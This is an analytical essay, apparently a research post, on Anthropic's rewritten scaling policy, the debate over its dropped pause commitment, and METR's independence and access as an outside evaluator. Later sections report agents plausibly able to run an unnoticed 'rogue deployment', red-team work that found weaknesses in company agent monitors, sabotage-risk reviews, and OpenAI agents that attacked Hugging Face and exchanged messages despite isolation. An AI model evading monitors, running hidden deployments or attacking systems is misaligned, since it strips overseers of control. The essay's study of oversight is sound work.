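Karnofsky said the original idea was meant to make developers work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". He thought a few companies far ahead of the rest might conceivably slow down, but the idea never depended on it.

The 2023 ARC Evals post partly supports Karnofsky. In it, ARC Evals hoped for better safeguards, experience with testing and eventually regulation, but didn't predict that companies would halt together. The post's escape clause, which he quotes at length, covers the possibility that a careful developer might have to keep going because others had. He now thinks the clause overestimated how much the world would learn from the tests, and he would tone down its language about immediate catastrophic risk.

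But ARC Evals prescribed a halt in its bioweapon example if security failed, and the prospect of a halt was its main reason why people worried about AI could support RSPs. The policies were supposed to work through halts, even if halting wasn't their goal. Karnofsky would reply that the threat of embarrassment is enough, because a company will work hard to avoid missing its own published standard. That may be true, but someone who joined in 2023 to get a conditional pause was promised more than that.

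His own writing seems consistent. In the comments, readers reviewed what he had published on RSPs and on "if-then commitments", the general name for promises of this type, and found that he had described escape clauses and stressed regulation. One reader suggested that he might always have wanted the policies to promise a pause, because the promise would push companies to prepare, without thinking that a company should actually stop alone. If so, the wording never matched the intention, which outsiders could not see.

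### What Anthropic's staff had told people

Habryka wrote that he had asked Anthropic employees about a promise he believed the company had made not to push forward the most advanced AI. In his account, they denied that promise but told him he should hold the company to the thresholds in its RSP. He wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Odysseus was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Several also said that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers.

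Habryka was reporting private conversations, and he has criticised Anthropic for years. But he pointed to a public exchange in which Evan Hubinger had defended the policy as a clear commitment. Hubinger replied that he had been answering a claim that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. He said it did, and that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a separate question. Habryka compared this to a website that tells a worried user it has committed never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them.

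Hubinger has a point that he was asked what the policy required, and explaining that didn't guarantee the policy would stay the same. But people asked because they wanted to know what Anthropic would do, and a commitment that Anthropic can rewrite alone is a much weaker guide to that than the word "commitment" suggests.

Karnofsky said he hadn't come across such assurances, though he had been at the company full-time for only about a year. He was surprised at how few specific examples people gave of who had promised what, or of who had made important decisions because of it. He accepted that it had been "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. This admission runs against his employer's interest, and the old policy's opening sentence supports it. So there is strong evidence that Anthropic let people believe it had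 made a firmer promise than it had, but no comparable evidence that anyone set out to deceive them.

After the change, Habryka declared if-then commitments dead. He thought the AI safety community had put most of its talent and money into them and the tests they depended on, when it should have pressed governments to slow AI down directly, for example by making developers liable for harm or restricting new data centres. Another commenter, who had argued with him about this earlier, conceded that Habryka's view of RSPs had "aged better".

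Karnofsky disagreed with the lesson. He wrote that politicians had been less willing to slow AI down than he had hoped, but that this counted even more against campaigning for an immediate pause. He thought that a global pause in 2023, compared with one at the point where Anthropic's first policy implied stopping, would have lost a lot of useful safety research and prevented almost no risk. Habryka answered that he hadn't been arguing for a sudden pause in 2023, and that a short one would have been useful mainly as practice for later ones. Neither could show what the same people would have achieved by lobbying instead, and Habryka withdrew part of his estimate of how much safety work RSPs had directed.

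### GovAI's second thoughts

Williams and Freund, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, described their first reaction as "rather negative". They thought dropping the promise made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. A broken promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and a pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. A report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead won't have the same effect.

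They became more positive as they studied the details. They compared three options for a company that can't meet its own requirements. It could keep the promise and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and introduce other measures. They preferred the third option.

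People who had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause put little value on the promise, so they saw its withdrawal as a small loss. By the same reasoning, someone who had thought a pause reasonably likely, perhaps because Anthropic's staff said so, would see a larger one.

They still objected that Anthropic mostly sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. In their view, it could have promised minimum spending on its safety goals or required the board's approval before releasing very capable models. They wrote that if Anthropic really believes no company can solve the problem alone, it should campaign harder for regulation than it had. They also feared that other companies would copy the loosened commitments but not the Risk Reports.

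Karnofsky had written that governments hadn't come close to requiring companies to pause under certain circumstances. A commenter asked how such a requirement would differ from the European code of practice, which sets a condition for proceeding. One possible answer is that companies still judge the risk themselves under the code, which was also a weakness of the promise Anthropic dropped.

### Whether the promise would have held

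Critics had said that Anthropic would abandon the promise when keeping it became expensive, and Anthropic abandoned it before it had cost the company anything. Habryka's specific prediction about the security requirement came true. Karnofsky's account is compatible with this criticism. He began pushing for the change three months before Claude Opus 4 launched, so he wasn't reacting to one inconvenient test result, but he did want to avoid a cost he foresaw. Internal records could show whether anyone at Anthropic seriously planned for a pause, for example by estimating what six months would cost. If nobody did, the promise never expressed much more than a hope.

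Anthropic withdrew the commitment by using its general power to amend the policy, not the escape clause that defenders of the change point to. The clause shows that the promise was conditional, but it applied only when a rival was careless, and in February 2026 Anthropic said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The power to amend had no such condition, so Anthropic could end the commitment whenever it chose, even if all its rivals were careful.

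Part of ARC Evals' clause survives in the new policy. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies continuing partly by its rivals' behaviour, it must describe in a Risk Report what it knows about those rivals and what it has done to promote regulation. The board and the trust must approve the report. ARC Evals had wanted a developer to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger first, but Anthropic doesn't require this of itself. Anthropic would, however, have to tell the public, while ARC Evals asked only that the company tell its staff, its board and the authorities.

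The remaining argument is that an honest policy does more good than a promise nobody would keep. Some later evidence supports it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the first stage of training would begin at least six weeks late, in January, and Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and would wait 14 days before using each newly trained frontier model to help develop the next ones.

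Anthropic held back without a binding promise to do so. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company was using the extra weeks to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its model weights. The pause came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors were watching its revenue closely. In the discussion of Karnofsky's essay, an Anthropic employee had predicted that if a company ever paused, it would do so because it wanted to anyway, not because of its policy.

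The delay is weaker evidence than it looks, however. By November OpenAI had paused too, and politicians and the public were far more worried than in February, so Anthropic wasn't alone in raising the alarm. Six weeks is also short compared with the years Karnofsky thought security against state attackers might take. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't ready to trust Anthropic based on its record. He thought it sometimes did the right thing even when that hurt the company and sometimes didn't, and that its idea of good practice was still "woefully inadequate". Anthropic hopes to lead a race towards better safety practices, but he worried that it was also drawing others into the race to build superintelligence.

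The Roadmap has had one clear success. Anthropic aimed to have an internal method of finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027 that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October. Non-binding goals can evidently motivate work, as Karnofsky had hoped. However, this goal didn't require Anthropic to reduce sales or delay training, and Anthropic itself compared the method with the outsiders' work.

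A harder test would be a Risk Report in which Anthropic concludes that a model poses a high risk. If the company then held the model back, or published the finding and faced the criticism, it would have been candid about a risk that the old promise might have led it to play down. If Anthropic instead kept reporting low risk by thin margins while models grew more capable and outside reviewers objected, the critics would have the better case, because the pressure Karnofsky blamed on the promise would have continued without it. Anthropic's case would also be stronger if other companies adopted Risk Reports in their next policies, and weaker if they only deleted their own conditions for stopping.

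Anthropic has begun to look for a limit that doesn't depend on one company's thresholds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic's October Roadmap included a plan for policies on the pace of AI research, in addition to rules about releasing dangerous models. In November Amodei called for laws requiring outside tests and measures against runaway self-improvement. Such laws would address the complaint that Anthropic had named a collective problem and done too little about it. They would also bind Anthropic in a way its own policy is no longer meant to.

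## METR's money, access and staff ties with the AI companies

Anthropic has given METR more access than any other outside tester. METR also proposed responsible scaling policies, so it now measures, with the companies' permission, the abilities it once asked them to set limits on. If that relationship has made METR lenient, its findings deserve less weight.

### Why the proposal gave ARC Evals a stake

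An RSP needs competent testers, and there were few in 2023. METR (then ARC Evals) also hoped for rules that would include outside audits. If companies adopted the idea, ARC Evals' skills would matter more, and it would need those same companies to give it access to their models. Most people who propose a method have some interest in its success, and we can't infer from ARC Evals' interest why it made the proposal.

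METR has at least tried not to make itself indispensable. It wrote that it wanted to design tests that a government, a company's own staff or another outside group could run.

A tester can become too close to a company through shared aims or through dependence. People who have worked together and all want to prevent an AI catastrophe may accept one another's reasoning too easily, even if neither side depends on the other. A tester that does depend on a company may see a flaw but say less about it. Rules on money and publication can limit dependence, but they do little about shared assumptions, which reviewers from a different background are more likely to question.

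### Donations and free tokens

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and, in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, that it takes no payment for its evaluations. Donations provide most of its funding. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. Having a regulator as a paying client may slightly balance METR's ties to the companies.

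METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. It used to be less strict. Beth Barnes, who started ARC Evals, wrote under the username elizabethbarnes that METR was open to donations from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as one example of why METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

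Her other example, free use of the companies' models, still applies. Companies charge by the token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all given METR free tokens. METR calls the amount significant but gives no figure. According to Barnes, several companies also let it use their models for its own research when it wasn't testing anything for them. METR could presumably buy a lot of this use with $71 million, but not access to an unreleased model or the records of how a company trained one. That access is therefore the most valuable thing a company can withhold.

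METR can evaluate an American company's unreleased model only if the company gives it access. Of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 involved a partnership with the developer, always OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their weights, so METR didn't need permission.

### The terms of access

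METR later said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described its early work with the companies as informal pilots, or research collaborations, that provided no meaningful oversight, and said it had lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. A non-disclosure agreement covered all of this work, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. The companies had made no formal promise to let the findings influence a release.

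When ARC Evals proposed that test results should decide whether a company stops, its own best-known tests couldn't have supported such a decision, and it couldn't have warned the public if the results had been bad. The companies were giving it some non-public access and computing credits, but METR wrote that it still had no formal arrangement for testing new models before their developers scaled them up or released them.

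METR keeps some of its dealings with AI companies confidential. METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, which apply to its relationships with those companies, its policy work, its funding and any models it can use. The system limits which METR staff know what. This protects the companies from leaks, but it also means that outsiders may not know which companies METR is dealing with at a given time. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

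METR's access has grown considerably since 2023, and so has its freedom to publish.

| Work | What METR could examine | What METR could publish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, to March 2023 | Early versions, without the access for a proper evaluation | No right to disclose its findings |
| Review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions | Its own review |
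| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | The most capable internal models at four companies | Its conclusions, with some redactions |
| Research speed at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and interviews with staff | Its main conclusions, but less than half of the evidence it found most informative |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Assessments without prior approval, with limited redactions |

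### People who worked on both sides

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, worked with METR in 2023 to develop RSPs and pitch them to companies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that he began spending much of his time advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, and joined it full-time a few months later, in January 2025. In 2023 he assumed that companies knew better than he did what they could achieve and would object to anything they couldn't, as he later did himself at Anthropic.

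In September 2023 Anthropic named Paul Christiano, who supplied much of the proposal's content, as one of the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. He stepped down in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

Chris Painter, who had helped with the 2023 post, had risen to president of METR by September 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, who had answered Leahy and Alfour, has since joined METR's technical staff. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at a leading lab, and that its fundraising limits how many it can attract, given what the AI companies pay.

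The field was small, and people who cared about AI risk had few places to work on it, so these moves are not evidence of anyone's motives. But they do mean that many of the people who can judge a company's safety argument know the people who wrote it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has also acknowledged working from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

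Ties like these, and ties through donors, were among Karnofsky's reasons for not requiring outside review of Anthropic more widely. METR bans donations from company employees, which deals with one kind of tie. Its rules also require it to reduce other conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, but it can't easily replace staff who have friends at Anthropic with equally skilled people who don't.

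### What METR now says about policies and pauses

Describing its work on RSPs, METR writes on its website that it "prototyped" a way for developers to scale their safeguards to their systems' measured abilities, and that many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. It now describes its mission as discovering and publishing evidence about AI systems, their risks and how well safeguards work. METR neither calls for a pause there nor argues against one, much as ARC Evals took no group position in 2023. It warns that people might see the danger and still fail to coordinate to avert it.

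METR has been more critical of relying on tests before release, arguing in January 2025 that they don't adequately manage the risk because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. That is a problem for policies that require safeguards only on release, as OpenAI's does at its High threshold.

METR now proposes that developers let it study three questions and share the evidence with the public. It would examine a company's internal incidents and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. It would ask whether the company's agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them. It would also estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Under the 2023 proposal, developers would state in advance, in their RSPs, what they would do about a bad result, whereas the new proposal leaves the response to others.

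### METR's published criticism

Since 2025 METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts in which it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR thought the exercise came much closer to the scrutiny it wanted, but that the methods used wouldn't have held up against a developer trying to game the review. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, again with access to the unredacted version, and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

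The May 2026 review, which covered the risk from AI automating research, was harsher. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff's use of the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answers were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it completely. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low.

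METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and it recommended that readers use the original. This kept Anthropic's mistakes on the record, when a dependent tester might well have fixed them privately. But METR's criticism didn't threaten a product, since Opus 4.6 had already been out for months. Rejecting a company's conclusion while a release depended on it would be stronger evidence of METR's independence.

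In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to private information on how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without people knowing about it. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported similar results after three weeks of testing OpenAI's monitoring.

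In August 2026 METR published an investigation, carried out in partnership with OpenAI, of the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. It found that hundreds of agents had taken part, and that agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages. OpenAI gave METR access even though few companies would want an outsider to publish such findings about their product. The attack was already public, however, so refusing would also have been embarrassing. In September Painter gave written testimony to the US Senate about the attack and similar risks across the industry.

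### Restraint and redactions

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the work at the four companies, lists some choices METR made that made the exercise easier for them. METR offered companies a "silent exit option", which let them withdraw without publicity. It set a high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to METR's main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on abilities or safety.

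METR stood by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim that one can't defend is often good practice. But the choices all favoured the companies, and readers can't tell how much they changed the report. The most troubling choice was to let a company leave without public notice. If a fifth company had joined, seen a damaging draft and left, the public would still see a report on four companies. METR wrote that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose. These choices support the critics' view that access makes METR more restrained, but they show only that METR was restrained. It might have been just as cautious about claims it couldn't defend if it had owed the companies nothing.

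In its next large assessment, from mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed AI's own help explained much of the increase. On benchmarks, the company seemed to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. METR's team had some disagreements and uncertainty about the estimates.

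That finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace and which was about to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

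The evidence Anthropic took out matters for its own policy, in which a doubled rate of progress can cross the automated-research threshold. METR compared the company with itself a year earlier on well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to the overall pace of AI progress, so METR's estimate isn't the same measure, though it sounds very similar. An outsider would need the removed evidence to work out whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR has seen that evidence and reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain how to interpret it.

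### The promise to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, while METR was doing that work, Dario Amodei proposed that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He committed Anthropic to this regardless of what other companies did, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it.

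Amodei suggested METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. Four days later, Gyges (2026) disagreed in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praising METR's candour but arguing that it had too few staff, wasn't really independent, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges thought that if METR had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants, it would probably have to recuse itself because of its social ties. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have government backing.

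Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's employees may talk to these staff as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

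Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR can then say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), only METR has reached the highest of three tiers. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

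These terms are much better than those of 2023, and they answer part of Gyges's criticism, because Anthropic has given up control over whether METR publishes. But they don't give METR the power to stop anything, and Anthropic can still end the arrangement. The heavy redactions in November don't show that Anthropic broke its new promise, because Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that assessment had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The embedded team's first published assessment will be a better test of how narrow the categories are.

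Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubted that six people could do the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design their own tests, and that some things would go unreviewed. He still preferred the arrangement to none, and wanted Anthropic to add evaluators as its models became more capable.

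OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but one of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would make evaluators' work harder even if the dismissals were justified.

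On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to give. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the four groups were good choices but that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

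Apollo, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, published some of its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.
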